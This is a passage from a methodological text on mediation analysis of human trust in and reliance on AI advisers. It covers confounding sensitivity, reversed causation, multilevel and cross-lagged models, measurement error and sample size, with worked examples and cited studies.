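Researchers can't prove that trust is ignorable, but they can calculate how badly this assumption would have to fail to change their conclusion. Imai and colleagues' sensitivity analysis represents the failure with ρ (rho), the correlation between the error terms in the equations for trust and for the switch rate. The error terms contain everything that influences trust or switching but isn't in the equations. ρ is zero if trust is ignorable, and positive if an omitted factor raises both trust and switching.

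The data can't supply ρ, because fitting the regressions makes the estimated residuals uncorrelated whatever the truth is. The researcher therefore tries one value after another and calculates the indirect effect that each implies:

indirect effect = (*a* × *s*_Y / *s*_M) × [*r* − ρ × √((1 − *r*²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here *s*_M and *s*_Y are the standard deviations of trust and of the switch rate among people with the same adviser, and *r* is the correlation between trust and the switch rate among those people. Suppose a version of the imagined experiment with more cases per person gives the same effects as before, with *s*_M = 2 and *s*_Y = 0.20. Then *r* = *b* × *s*_M / *s*_Y = 0.04 × 2 / 0.20 = 0.4, and the formula gives:

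| ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.138 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.157 |
| 0.31 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | −0.026 | 0.226 |

The row for 0.31 matches the earlier example, in which readiness to trust inflated *b* from 0.01 to 0.04. The indirect effect disappears at ρ = 0.4 because the formula gives zero whenever ρ equals *r*. A mediation claim is therefore fragile when trust and reliance are weakly correlated. If the correlation were .15, close to the average in Patton's review, a ρ of 0.15 would remove the indirect effect.

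Translating ρ into the strength of a single confounder makes it easier to judge whether a given value is plausible. The square of ρ is the share of the unexplained variation in trust that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for switching. If the two shares are equal, a ρ of 0.4 would require a very strong confounder, one that accounted for 40% of the unexplained variation in both trust and switching, whereas a ρ of 0.15 would require only 15% of both.

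The sign of ρ also matters. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The public-order report lowered tolerance of the Klan by an average of 0.54 points compared with the free-speech report, and 0.51 points of that drop seemed to come through students' concern for public order. The estimated indirect effect would be zero at ρ = −0.68, and allowing for sampling error, it could be zero from about −0.49.

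The most worrying confounder was political ideology, because conservative students might be more concerned about public order and also more tolerant of the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so the true indirect effect would be stronger than the estimate.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report this kind of analysis in *The As-If Machine*. They tested a system that helps people write stories about how a policy risk might affect their own lives. The proposed mediator was how close the risk felt, and the outcome was support for policies to address it. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the indirect effect was 0.17 compared with reading an expert's story and 0.33 compared with using the system to write about something unrelated. Both intervals were well above zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues nevertheless say that these estimates do not identify causal mediation, because they did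 not randomize closeness. They plot the indirect effects against ρ and report that both would fall to zero at a ρ of about 0.40. In a second experiment, with 894 people, the thresholds were 0.56 and 0.62.

In the first experiment's comparison with unrelated writing, the total effect on policy support was 0.10 and not statistically significant. An indirect effect of 0.33 therefore implies a direct effect of about −0.23. Writing the story may have reduced support in some other way, but a confounder that inflated *b* would produce the same pattern.

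Other studies are less thorough. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how images affect views of congresswomen, treats its mediation analysis as exploratory and gives the ρ at which each indirect effect disappears. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did no formal sensitivity analysis.

The method relies on the linear equations and doesn't cover confounders that the system causes, such as the errors people see. These confounders could make an estimated indirect effect badly wrong even if its threshold for ρ is high.

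Other methods calculate the full range of indirect effects that a confounder of limited strength would allow. The range is "sharp" if nobody could narrow it without assuming more. In 2016 *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* gave sharp bounds for ratios of probabilities, which suit yes-or-no outcomes. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, give them for differences in averages, such as differences in switch rates. Their method doesn't require linear equations, and it describes the confounder with two numbers:

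- *k* is the largest share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder could account for.
- *g* limits how closely the confounder is tied to the mediator. If *g* is 1.1, people with a particular trust rating are at most 10% more likely than others with the same adviser to have any given level of the confounder.

Confounding within each group can shift the estimate by up to *s* × √(*k* × (*g* − 1)), where *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome after accounting for the mediator. In the imagined experiment, *s* is about 0.18. With *k* = 0.25 and *g* = 1.1, the shift is up to 0.029 for each adviser, or 0.058 for the two combined, so the indirect effect could be between about 0.02 and 0.14. If *g* is 1.25 instead, the range is about −0.01 to 0.17, which includes zero.

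In a similar example, Ohnishi and Li reanalysed an experiment with 265 people on how news about immigration affects the harm people expect from immigration, with negative emotion as the mediator. The estimated indirect effect was 0.59 on a scale from 2 to 8. With *g* at 1.1, the range of possible effects stayed above zero when *k* was 0.25 but not when *k* was 0.5. With *g* at 1.25, the range included zero for every *k* they tried. These ranges are wide partly because they allow for the worst case, in which confounding distorts the two groups in opposite directions. A range that includes zero means only that confounding could explain the result, not that it probably does.

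### Reversed arrows

Reliance can also influence trust. Someone who has followed an adviser's recommendations may rate the adviser more highly to justify having done so. If a researcher measures trust and reliance over the same period, a model in which the adviser changes reliance and reliance changes trust fits the data exactly as well as the usual model, in which the adviser changes trust and trust changes reliance.

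With the numbers from the sensitivity analysis, a regression of trust on the switch rate and the adviser would show that each extra 0.10 in the switch rate is associated with 0.4 more points of trust. The adviser raises the switch rate by 0.20, so the indirect effect through reliance is 0.8 points of trust, out of a total effect of 2. A researcher could therefore use the same data to report either that trust mediates 40% of the adviser's effect on reliance or that reliance mediates 40% of the adviser's effect on trust.

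The size of the indirect effect can't show which causal model is right. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) give an example in which the true model has an indirect effect of 0.04. Reversing the arrow between the mediator and the outcome raises the indirect effect to 0.65, although the reversed model is wrong and both models fit equally well. They report that reviewers often ask researchers to try the reversed model to see which one "wins", and they reject this practice.

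*Response to Thoemmes and Lemmer 2019 regarding mediation analysis* defends the reversed analysis for experiments that measure the mediator after the outcome, where it may help to expose artificial mediation. The reversed analysis is a useful reminder that the outcome may affect the mediator, but if both orders fit equally well, the data cannot show which is correct.

Study design can rule out many of the alternatives. Cintron and Thoemmes count 25 models that researchers could estimate from three variables and that would fit equally well. Randomly assigning the treatment leaves only three: trust influences reliance, reliance influences trust, or something else influences both. Measuring trust before the decisions ensures that those decisions did not influence the rating. But reliance in earlier cases could still influence both the rating and later reliance. A participant who got used to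 accepting advice in the first ten cases may, as a result, rate the adviser more highly and keep accepting its advice in the next ten.

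## How are repeated ratings of trust analysed?

Repeated ratings contain information about two relationships between trust and reliance. The within-person effect is how a person's reliance changes when their own trust changes. The between-person effect is the difference in reliance between people who generally trust the adviser more and those who generally trust it less.

These effects can even have opposite signs. Suppose three people use the same adviser, and each rates their trust before each of two blocks of cases:

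| Person | Trust, then switch rate (block 1) | Trust, then switch rate (block 2) | Average trust | Average switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0.60 | 5, 0.70 | 4 | 0.65 |
| B | 5, 0.50 | 7, 0.60 | 6 | 0.55 |
| C | 7, 0.40 | 9, 0.50 | 8 | 0.45 |

Each person's trust rises by two points and their switch rate rises by 0.10, so the within-person slope is +0.05 per point of trust. But average trust is two points higher for B than for A, and two points higher again for C, while the switch rate is 0.10 lower at each step, so the between-person slope is −0.05. This could happen if C is the most skilled. She would often agree with the adviser and therefore rate it highly, but when they disagreed she would be confident in her own answer and usually keep it.

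All three people relied on the adviser more when they trusted it more, but a regression that treats the six pairs as if they came from six people gives a slope of about −0.023, which would suggest that trust slightly reduces reliance. This pooled slope is an average of the within-person and between-person slopes, weighted by the share of the variation in trust that is within people and the share that is between them. Here the shares are 27% and 73%, so the pooled slope is 0.27 × 0.05 − 0.73 × 0.05 = −0.023. *Fatigue is associated with disease activity in some, but not all, patients*, a study of arthritis that faced the same problem, calls such an estimate an unknown "blend".

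Mediation analysis needs the within-person slope to estimate the effect a better adviser has by changing a person's trust. Researchers usually get this slope by centring the ratings, which means subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings. A, B and C then all have ratings of −1 and +1, and the slope is +0.05. Researchers can add each person's average as a separate predictor to estimate the between-person slope.

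Centring also controls for some confounders. Centred scores are unrelated to anything about a person that stays constant (Bogaert, Loh and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Ignoring Random Slopes*), so a lasting readiness to trust AI can't inflate the within-person slope, even if nobody measured it. Influences that change during the task can still inflate it. If the cases in block 2 were harder, A, B and C might all have switched more for that reason, and the slope of +0.05 would not be an effect of trust either.

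### Mediation within each person

In the imagined experiment, each participant has only one adviser, so the adviser's effect on trust is a difference between people, and centring removes it from the ratings. To estimate both links within people, the researcher would have to let each participant use both advisers, for several blocks each and in random order. The model is then:

trust = *i*₁_j + *a*_j × adviser + error

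next switch rate = *i*₂_j + *b*_j × (trust − person's average trust) + *c′*_j × adviser + error

The subscript *j* stands for the person. Each person has their own starting levels, effect of the adviser on trust (*a*_j), effect of trust on switching (*b*_j) and direct effect (*c′*_j). Such a model is called multilevel because it has ratings at one level and people at another.

Person *j*'s indirect effect is *a*_j × *b*_j. It is tempting to multiply the average *a* by the average *b* to get the average indirect effect, but the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. Bauer, Preacher and Gil (2006), in *Conceptualizing and Testing Random Indirect Effects and Moderated Mediation in Multilevel Models*, give the correct formula:

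average indirect effect = *a* × *b* + covariance of *a*_j and *b*_j

The covariance is positive if people whose trust responds strongly to the adviser also tend to be those whose reliance responds strongly to trust. With *a* = 2, *b* = 0.04 and a covariance of 0.01, the average indirect effect is 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. Two imaginary populations show where the extra term comes from. Each consists of two equally large groups, and in both populations *a* averages 2 and *b* averages 0.04:

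| Population | Group | *a*_j | *b*_j | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Attentive | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| P | Inattentive | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **P** | **Average** | **2** | **0.04** | **0.09** |
| Q | Trust responds to the adviser | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | Reliance responds to trust | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| **Q** | **Average** | **2** | **0.04** | **0** |

In population Q, the better adviser doesn't change anyone's reliance by changing their trust, but multiplying the averages gives an indirect effect of 0.08. The covariance of *a* and *b* is −0.08, which cancels this product. The average indirect effect can also differ from zero when *a* and *b* both average zero.

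Bogaert and colleagues note that a covariance between the two links may come from an omitted characteristic that strengthens or weakens both. In population P, that characteristic is attentiveness. People who watch the adviser's record closely may adjust their trust more and also base more of their decisions on that trust.

An average can also hide large differences between people. If *a*_j and *b*_j follow normal distributions, the variance of the indirect effect across people is:

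*b*²σ*a*² + *a*²σ*b*² + σ*a*²σ*b*² + 2*ab* × covariance + covariance²

Here σ*a* and σ*b* are the standard deviations of *a*_j and *b*_j. If they are 1 and 0.02, and the other numbers are as before, the standard deviation of the indirect effect is about 0.07. Someone one standard deviation below the average of 0.09 would have an indirect effect of about 0.02. This spread is different from the standard error of the average, which shrinks as the study gets larger.

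To get the covariance directly, researchers have to estimate the two equations together. Bauer and colleagues do this by stacking the mediator and the outcome in a single column of data, with each value labelled, so that ordinary multilevel software can fit both equations at once. This takes a lot of data. In their simulations with 25 people and four measurements each, the software failed to find a solution 93% of the time. With 100 people and four measurements each, it failed 17% of the time, and only 49% of attempts gave a solution with no estimate stuck at a limit, such as a variance of zero. Adding measurements per person helped more than adding people. For the same total of 800 measurements, 50 people measured 16 times gave solutions without this problem in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for 200 people measured four times.

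When the software gives a warning, many researchers simplify the model by giving everyone the same *a*, *b* and *c′*. Bogaert and colleagues simulated this with samples of 20 to 100 people. If *a*_j and *b*_j covaried, the simpler model gave a biased average indirect effect, and collecting more data didn't reduce the bias. In several conditions, its 95% intervals never contained the true value. If the covariance was zero, the average was correct but the standard errors were too small. The full model gave reasonable estimates of the average indirect effect even when one of its variances was estimated as zero, so a warning about a zero variance is a poor reason on its own to simplify.

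### Lagged models and feedback

A lagged model uses trust after one block to predict reliance in the next, which keeps the rating ahead of the decisions it is supposed to explain. A common version is:

switch rate in block *t* + 1 = intercept + *b* × trust after block *t* + *h* × switch rate in block *t* + *c′* × adviser + error

The equation includes the earlier switch rate, with coefficient *h*, because a habit of accepting advice can raise both trust ratings and later reliance. Without this term, *b* would include some of the habit's effect on reliance.

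But the earlier switch rate is also a result of the adviser and of earlier trust, so holding it constant removes part of the effect the researcher may want to measure. The *b* in this equation measures only the effect on the next block, while a change in trust can affect behaviour for much longer. Suppose one extra point of trust adds 0.05 to the next block's switch rate, half of any change in trust persists to the next rating, and an extra 0.10 in the switch rate adds 0.2 points to the trust rating that follows. A one-point rise in trust after block 1 then raises the switch rate in block 2 by 0.05. Trust after block 2 is 0.6 points higher, with 0.5 persisting from the earlier rise and 0.1 coming from the higher switch rate. This raises the switch rate in block 3 by 0.03, and so on. Over all later blocks, the increases add up to 0.125, two and a half times the effect on the next block.

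Reliance can affect later trust because it changes what people see. A manager who hands a forecast to an AI system will find out how good the forecast was. If she makes the forecast herself, she may never learn what the system would have predicted. If she rarely uses the system because she doesn't trust it, she gets little evidence of how good it is, so her trust stays low even if the system is excellent. Experimenters can remove this difference in evidence by showing everyone the system's answer and the correct answer after every case, whether or not they relied on the system. Even then, wrong advice may reduce trust more in someone who followed it and lost money.

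Feedback also biases estimates that use centred ratings. A person's average trust includes ratings she gave after the decisions the researcher wants to explain. With two ratings, the centred value of the first is half the difference between the first and the second. If following the advice between the two ratings raised her second rating, it lowered the centred value of her first. Heavy reliance will then seem to follow low trust, and the estimate of *b* will be too small. This bias is worst with two or three ratings per person and shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

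### Cross-lagged models

Since trust and reliance may influence each other, some researchers estimate both directions at once. In a cross-lagged panel model, trust and reliance at one time both predict trust and reliance at the next. The path from earlier trust to later reliance is supposed to show the influence of trust on reliance, and the path from earlier reliance to later trust the influence of reliance on trust.

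Reading the paths this way requires that nothing unmeasured influences both variables and that earlier scores fully account for why some people stay high and others stay low. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that if people have stable, trait-like levels, the cross-lagged paths do not represent within-person relationships. Researchers can then be wrong about whether an influence exists, which direction is stronger and even whether the influence is positive or negative.

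A simple case shows how. Suppose trust and switching have no influence on each other, but a stable readiness to trust accounts for half the variation in each, and the rest is random. Any two measurements then correlate at .5, whether they are of trust, switching or one of each. The standardized path from earlier trust to later switching, with earlier switching held constant, is:

(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33

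The path from earlier switching to later trust is also 0.33. In this model, trust and reliance would appear to reinforce each other, although neither affects the other. One block's switch rate is an imperfect measure of a person's readiness to trust, so her trust rating adds information about that readiness and helps predict her later switching.

*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) found in simulations with realistic assumptions that the model is very likely to produce spurious effects and can sometimes underestimate real ones. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly selected pairs of correlated variables from a large longitudinal study and found apparent causal effects for almost all of them. A cross-lagged effect of trust on reliance therefore provides little evidence that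 trust influences reliance.

The best-known alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, gives each person a stable level of trust and a stable level of reliance, and estimates the lagged paths using departures from those levels. In the case above, it should show no influence in either direction. However, *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* notes that such models adjust for unmeasured confounders only if these stay constant over time. In its simulations, the models also gave biased estimates when they assumed the wrong form for the relationships.

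Not everyone accepts the alternative as the new standard. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* is a reply to Lucas, and Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports the argument that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences between people. That argument is fair for questions such as why some employees use AI far more than others over several years. It applies less to an hour-long experiment on what happens when a person's trust in an adviser changes.

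### Correlations of 0.80 to 0.95

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports some of the highest correlations between trust and later reliance. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. On each problem, they answered, saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 lay people answered science questions, one with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and the other with an overconfident AI. A third group, of 20 doctors, diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Rating trust so often seems to have had little effect on behaviour, since the switch rate on the science questions was 48.6% with the ratings and 49.9% without.

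Across the three groups, the correlation between trust and the switch rate on the next problem ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Patton's average correlation across earlier studies was about 0.15. Most of this gap could come from how Srinivasan and Thomason calculated their correlations. They pooled all participants' cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and sorted them into bins by the most recent trust rating. They then correlated each bin's trust level with its switch rate, giving more weight to bins with more cases.

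Each correlation is therefore calculated from at most 11 data points, one for each possible rating, and averaging within bins removes most of the variation in individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching is 0.50 on average and rises by 0.04 with each one-point increase in trust. With many cases in every bin, the bin averages would lie close to a straight line and their correlation with trust would be almost 1. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between trust and single decisions would be 0.04 × 2 / 0.5 = 0.16.

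Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within them. Sorting the cases from A, B and C into bins, with equal numbers of cases per block, gives:

| Trust rating | Who contributes | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0.60 |
| 5 | A and B | 0.60 |
| 7 | B and C | 0.50 |
| 9 | C | 0.50 |

The weighted correlation across these bins is −0.87, even though each person switches more when their trust is higher. Srinivasan and Thomason's figures are therefore neither within-person correlations nor correlations between people's average trust and average reliance. They could arise because people change their behaviour as their trust changes, because more trusting people switch more throughout, or for both reasons.

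The differences in behaviour are more informative than the correlations. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These gaps are large, but with 20 doctors, a few who distrusted the AI throughout could have supplied many of the low-trust cases. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this risk when they pool cases to test ways of improving reliance. They also tried averaging by person, but most comparisons at low or high trust then had fewer than ten people with enough cases. A regression of single decisions on centred trust ratings would avoid both problems, because it uses every disagreement and separates changes in one person's trust from differences between people.

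The same experiments give some idea of how closely trust follows an AI's record. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict people's trust ratings from what had happened so far in the session, such as whether the AI had recently been right. Their best method's predictions had a correlation of .51 with the ratings of people whose data had not been used to fit it, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The rest could include lasting differences between people, which pooling leaves in the comparison.

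### Beliefs and delegation from trial to trial

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, collected an even more detailed record. They had 240 American adults do ten trials each of three tasks, in random order, with what appeared to be the same AI. It was right 30% of the time at detecting grammar errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. On each trial, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance the AI would be right next time.

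That estimate measures perceived trustworthiness rather than perceived trust. Participants also rated their trust after every trial, but the main analyses of delegation use their beliefs about accuracy. People had to choose before seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't judge each piece of advice on its merits. This removes one of the main direct paths from accuracy to reliance.

People changed their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 54%. Participants typically moved about half as far, which in this example would mean an estimate of 57%. The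 researchers worked out how firmly people held their beliefs by asking them what they would think after one right or one wrong answer. Errors in those replies could account for part of the shortfall.

The more accurate people believed the AI to be before a trial, the more likely they were to delegate on that trial. The coefficient was 1.82 on the log-odds scale in one model and 1.67 in another, for a change in belief from 0% to 100%. With a coefficient of 1.82, someone with a 50% chance of delegating would have a chance of about 63% if her estimate of the AI's accuracy were 30 points higher. In a model that included both belief and self-confidence, higher self-confidence predicted less delegation, with coefficients of 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence.

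At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for image questions as for grammar. Because the AI's accuracy was tied to the task, this design could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task. The difference could reflect a large direct effect of accuracy, or people may simply have preferred to do the grammar task themselves. Biswas and colleagues did not estimate an indirect effect.

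The delegation models also used uncentred beliefs, so their coefficients mix changes within people and differences between people. Adding measures of general trust in automation, AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking lowered the estimate only from 1.82 to 1.76, which suggests that those traits explain little of the relationship. Other lasting differences between people could still explain some of it.

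A different analysis of the same data shows how much this can matter. Biswas and colleagues asked whether people's beliefs at the end of one task carried over to the start of the next:

| Method | Rise in the next starting belief per 10-point rise in the previous final belief |
|---|---|
| All people pooled | 4.3 points |
| Multilevel model, beliefs not centred | 3.0 points |
| Changes within each person only | 0.4 points (not significant) |

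They conclude from the larger estimates that people carry their beliefs from task to task. But those estimates could largely reflect differences between people who are optimistic about AI in every task and people who are pessimistic throughout. The within-person estimate has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.4 points, so it gives no clear evidence that a change in someone's belief during one task affects what they expect in the next.

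That carryover estimate of 0.4 points is probably too low, because each person contributed only two changes of task. Someone who began her second task with unusually high expectations probably also ended it with fairly high ones. Her high starting belief is the outcome for the first change of task, and her high final belief is the predictor for the second, which lowers the estimated within-person slope. Three tasks per person are too few to tell how far off the estimate is.

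## How do imprecise questionnaires and small samples distort the result?

Someone whose trust in an adviser is really a 6 might mark 5 one day and 7 the next because she was distracted or couldn't decide between two numbers. Psychologists call this random measurement error. A questionnaire's reliability (which is different from a system's reliability) is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than error.

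### How error moves trust into the direct path

In the imagined experiment with the 60% and 90% advisers, suppose real trust has a variance of 4 among people with the same adviser, and random error adds 1.7 to the variance of their ratings. Real trust then accounts for 4/5.7, or 70%, of the variance in ratings within each group. Errors cancel out in the group averages, so *a* is still 2. But if two people with the same adviser give ratings one point apart, their real trust differs by only 0.7 points on average, so *b* shrinks to 70% of its true size.

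| | Ratings without error | Ratings that are 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 0.04 | 0.028 |
| Indirect effect (2 × *b*) | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| Direct effect | 0.12 | 0.144 |
| Total effect | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The total effect doesn't depend on the ratings, so any reduction in the indirect effect is added to the direct effect. Part of a "direct" effect can therefore run through trust that the questionnaire didn't measure. Even if the whole effect of 0.20 ran through trust, these ratings would give an indirect effect of 0.14 and a direct effect of 0.06. In a large enough study, both would be statistically significant, and the researcher would report partial mediation.

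Random error in the ratings can't create an indirect effect in this experiment, because it only reduces the effect to 70% of its true size, which leaves a zero effect at zero. Surveys are more vulnerable, since the supposed cause is often a rating too. Suppose a system's perceived accuracy affects both people's trust in it and their intention to rely on it, with standardized effects of 0.5, and trust doesn't affect intention. If the accuracy ratings are 70% reliable, trust will seem to affect intention, with a *b* of about 0.09, because trust is correlated with the part of perceived accuracy that the ratings don't capture. According to *The trouble with triples*, a study of measurement error in mediation analysis, data from any causal arrangement of three variables can look like partial mediation when the measurements contain error, and such false findings become more likely as samples grow.

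Error in the measure of reliance does less harm. It makes the estimate of *b* less precise but doesn't change it on average, as long as *b* is in ordinary units such as switches per point of trust. Correlations, however, shrink with error in either measure. If trust ratings are 70% reliable and switch rates, often based on a handful of disagreements, are 50% reliable, a true correlation of .25 will appear as .25 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about .15. That is close to the average in Patton's review, so poor measurement may partly explain why trust and reliance have seemed so weakly related.

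Many trust questionnaires seem fairly reliable. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested an AI assistant with a warm or neutral manner and with or without personalized explanations. Its scales, including two for trust, had Cronbach's alphas from .87 to .98. Alpha estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the different items. At a reliability of .87, *b* would shrink by about 13%. But alpha misses errors that affect all of someone's answers on one occasion, such as those caused by a bad mood. Asking people again later would reveal some of these errors, but their trust may really have changed by then.

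Short questionnaires usually contain more measurement error than long ones. If a single item is 50% reliable, the average of three such items is 75% reliable and the average of 12 is 92% reliable. Researchers who ask about trust after every block therefore have to weigh the added reliability of a longer questionnaire against the risk of tiring participants.

### When several biases combine

Confounders usually make *b* too large, and so do trust items about reliance, while random measurement error makes it too small. Kenny (2025) notes that error and confounding can partly offset each other. Suppose the true *b* is 0.028, a confounder raises the estimate to 0.04, and 70% reliability lowers it back to 0.028. The estimate is now right by luck, and correcting for the error but not the confounder would make it worse by returning it to 0.04. A researcher can't tell whether her estimate is too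 high or too low unless she knows roughly how large each bias is.

Imprecise measurement of a confounder also distorts the result, because controlling for the confounder then removes only part of the bias. In the earlier example, readiness to trust AI inflated *b* from 0.01 to 0.04. Adding a perfect measure of readiness to the regression would bring *b* back to 0.01, but a measure that is 70% reliable would bring it down only to about 0.022, leaving 40% of the bias.

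### Correcting for error

Few researchers correct for measurement error. In *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Hayes, Allison and Alexander looked at 84 articles with mediation analyses published in *Psychological Science* between 2020 and 2025. All of them reported reliabilities, but only two used a model that accounted for measurement error.

The simplest correction is errors-in-variables regression. The researcher enters the questionnaire's reliability, and the software adjusts for the measurement error. In the imagined experiment, this amounts to dividing 0.028 by 0.70 to recover 0.04. In three real datasets, Hayes and colleagues found that the method's results matched those of a more complicated latent-variable model and were quite different from those of ordinary regression.

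The corrected result is only as accurate as the reliability figure. If the researcher assumed that 80% of the variation within each group was real, she would get 0.035, and if she assumed 60%, she would get 0.047. She also has to know whether her figure describes reliability within each group or across both groups together. The overall figure is higher, about 75%, because the difference between the advisers adds real variation. Dividing by 0.75 would therefore correct *b* too little, although software that expects the overall figure allows for this.

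A latent-variable model estimates measurement error from the answers themselves. It treats trust as an unobserved variable that influences the answers to several items, each with its own error. If those errors are unrelated, whatever the answers have in common must come from trust, and the model uses this common part as the mediator. Researchers usually fit such models with structural equation modelling, which estimates all the equations together.

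A latent-variable model treats whatever the answers to different items have in common as trust, including some people's tendency to agree with any statement and others' wish to please the researcher. An item about following advice can also violate the model's assumptions, because the part of the answer specific to that item may be related to reliance. And the model can't remove a confounder or show that trust came before reliance.

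A correction also cannot restore the information lost to measurement error. Dividing *b* by 0.70 also divides its standard error by 0.70, so the result is no more significant than before. Kenny warns that treating the mediator as a latent variable can greatly reduce a study's chance of detecting an effect. In the clinical trials simulated in *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, some latent-variable models had estimation problems with 50 people, but these problems eased in larger samples.

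*Sample Size Requirements for Simple and Complex Mediation Models* (2022) examined how the number of people needed depends on the number of items and how closely each item reflects the latent variable. *The chain-mediating effects of negative physical sensation and experiential avoidance*, a study of exercise anxiety, used these results to plan its sample. It reports that medium-sized effects require 80 people with ordinary scores and 270 with a latent-variable model. Cole and Preacher (2014) recommend more reliable measures, simpler models and corrections for measurement error. Better measures are the safest of these remedies because they reduce the error instead of relying on assumptions about it.

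### How many people does an indirect effect need?

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant effect if the effect exists. When the test requires both *a* and *b* to be significant, the power for the indirect effect is roughly the power for *a* multiplied by the power for *b*. If the true effects in the imagined experiment equal the estimates from its 64 participants, the power is 98% for *a* but only 60% for *b*, which gives 0.98 × 0.60, or 59%, for the indirect effect. If the ratings were 70% reliable, the power for the indirect effect would fall to about 41%. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 100 people with error-free ratings and about 150 with the less reliable ones.

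Making the two advisers more different helps to detect *a* but may not help to detect *b*. Kenny explains that the effective sample size for *b* is about *N* × (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the condition and the mediator. In the imagined experiment, *r*² is 0.2 without measurement error, so 64 people provide as much information about *b* as 51 would if the adviser had no effect on trust. If the researcher instead used a mediator that correlated .8 with the condition, such as a question about how often the adviser was right, the 64 people would provide as much information as 23.

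*Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* reports that tests of the indirect effect often have considerably more power than tests of a direct effect of the same size. In an example from Kenny, with 100 people and standardized paths of 0.3, the power to detect the indirect effect of 0.09 is 73%, while the power to detect a direct effect of 0.09 would be only about 14%. This difference makes studies more likely to miss a real direct effect and wrongly report "full" mediation.

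Fritz and MacKinnon published simulations in 2007 that many researchers use to plan their samples. They combined paths of 0.14 (small), 0.26, 0.39 (medium) and 0.59 (large) and found how many people each combination needed for 80% power. Fossum and Montoya, in *Replication Report*, repeated the simulations with new code, and 139 of their 144 sample sizes were within 5% of the originals. They were most concerned that Baron and Kenny's steps needed 135 people rather than 125 when *a* and the direct effect were medium and *b* was large.

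*Career awareness as a mediator between communication skills and entrepreneurial tendencies* cites earlier simulations in which researchers need about 71 people to test two medium paths with the bias-corrected bootstrap. Researchers who use a stricter test need slightly more.

Two well-known studies of trust had 32 and 44 participants, while Yazan and colleagues had 407. The table uses Fritz and MacKinnon's path sizes and multiplies the power for *a* by the power for *b*:

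| Size of both paths | People needed for 80% power | Power with 32 people | Power with 44 | Power with 407 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (small) | about 530 | 1% | 2% | 64% |
| 0.26 | about 160 | 8% | 14% | over 99% |
| 0.39 (medium) | about 74 | 29% | 47% | over 99% |
| 0.59 (large) | about 36 | 73% | 90% | over 99% |

If the standard deviation of trust among people with the same adviser is 2 points, a small *a* means that average trust differs by about half a point between two groups of equal size, and a large *a* means that it differs by more than two points. A study with 32 or 44 participants can be expected to find an indirect effect only if both links are large.

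Yazan and colleagues also divided their 407 participants among four versions of the assistant, so estimating the effect of warmth without personalization, for example, means comparing only about 200 people. They calculated that they had 80% power to detect direct effects of 0.20 or more on persuasion, their other outcome. The power to detect an indirect effect made up of two small paths would be closer to 40% than to 64%.

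Small studies can partly make up for their size by measuring each person several times. *Sample size determination for mediation analysis of longitudinal data* found that detecting a mediated effect with two medium paths, using the bootstrap test, required 44 people measured twice but only 23 measured five times. Those figures assume that lasting differences between people account for only a tenth of the variation. They probably account for more of the variation in trust ratings. If each person uses only one adviser, *a* is estimated by comparing different people, so more ratings from the same people add little information about it.

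### What missing and significant effects mean

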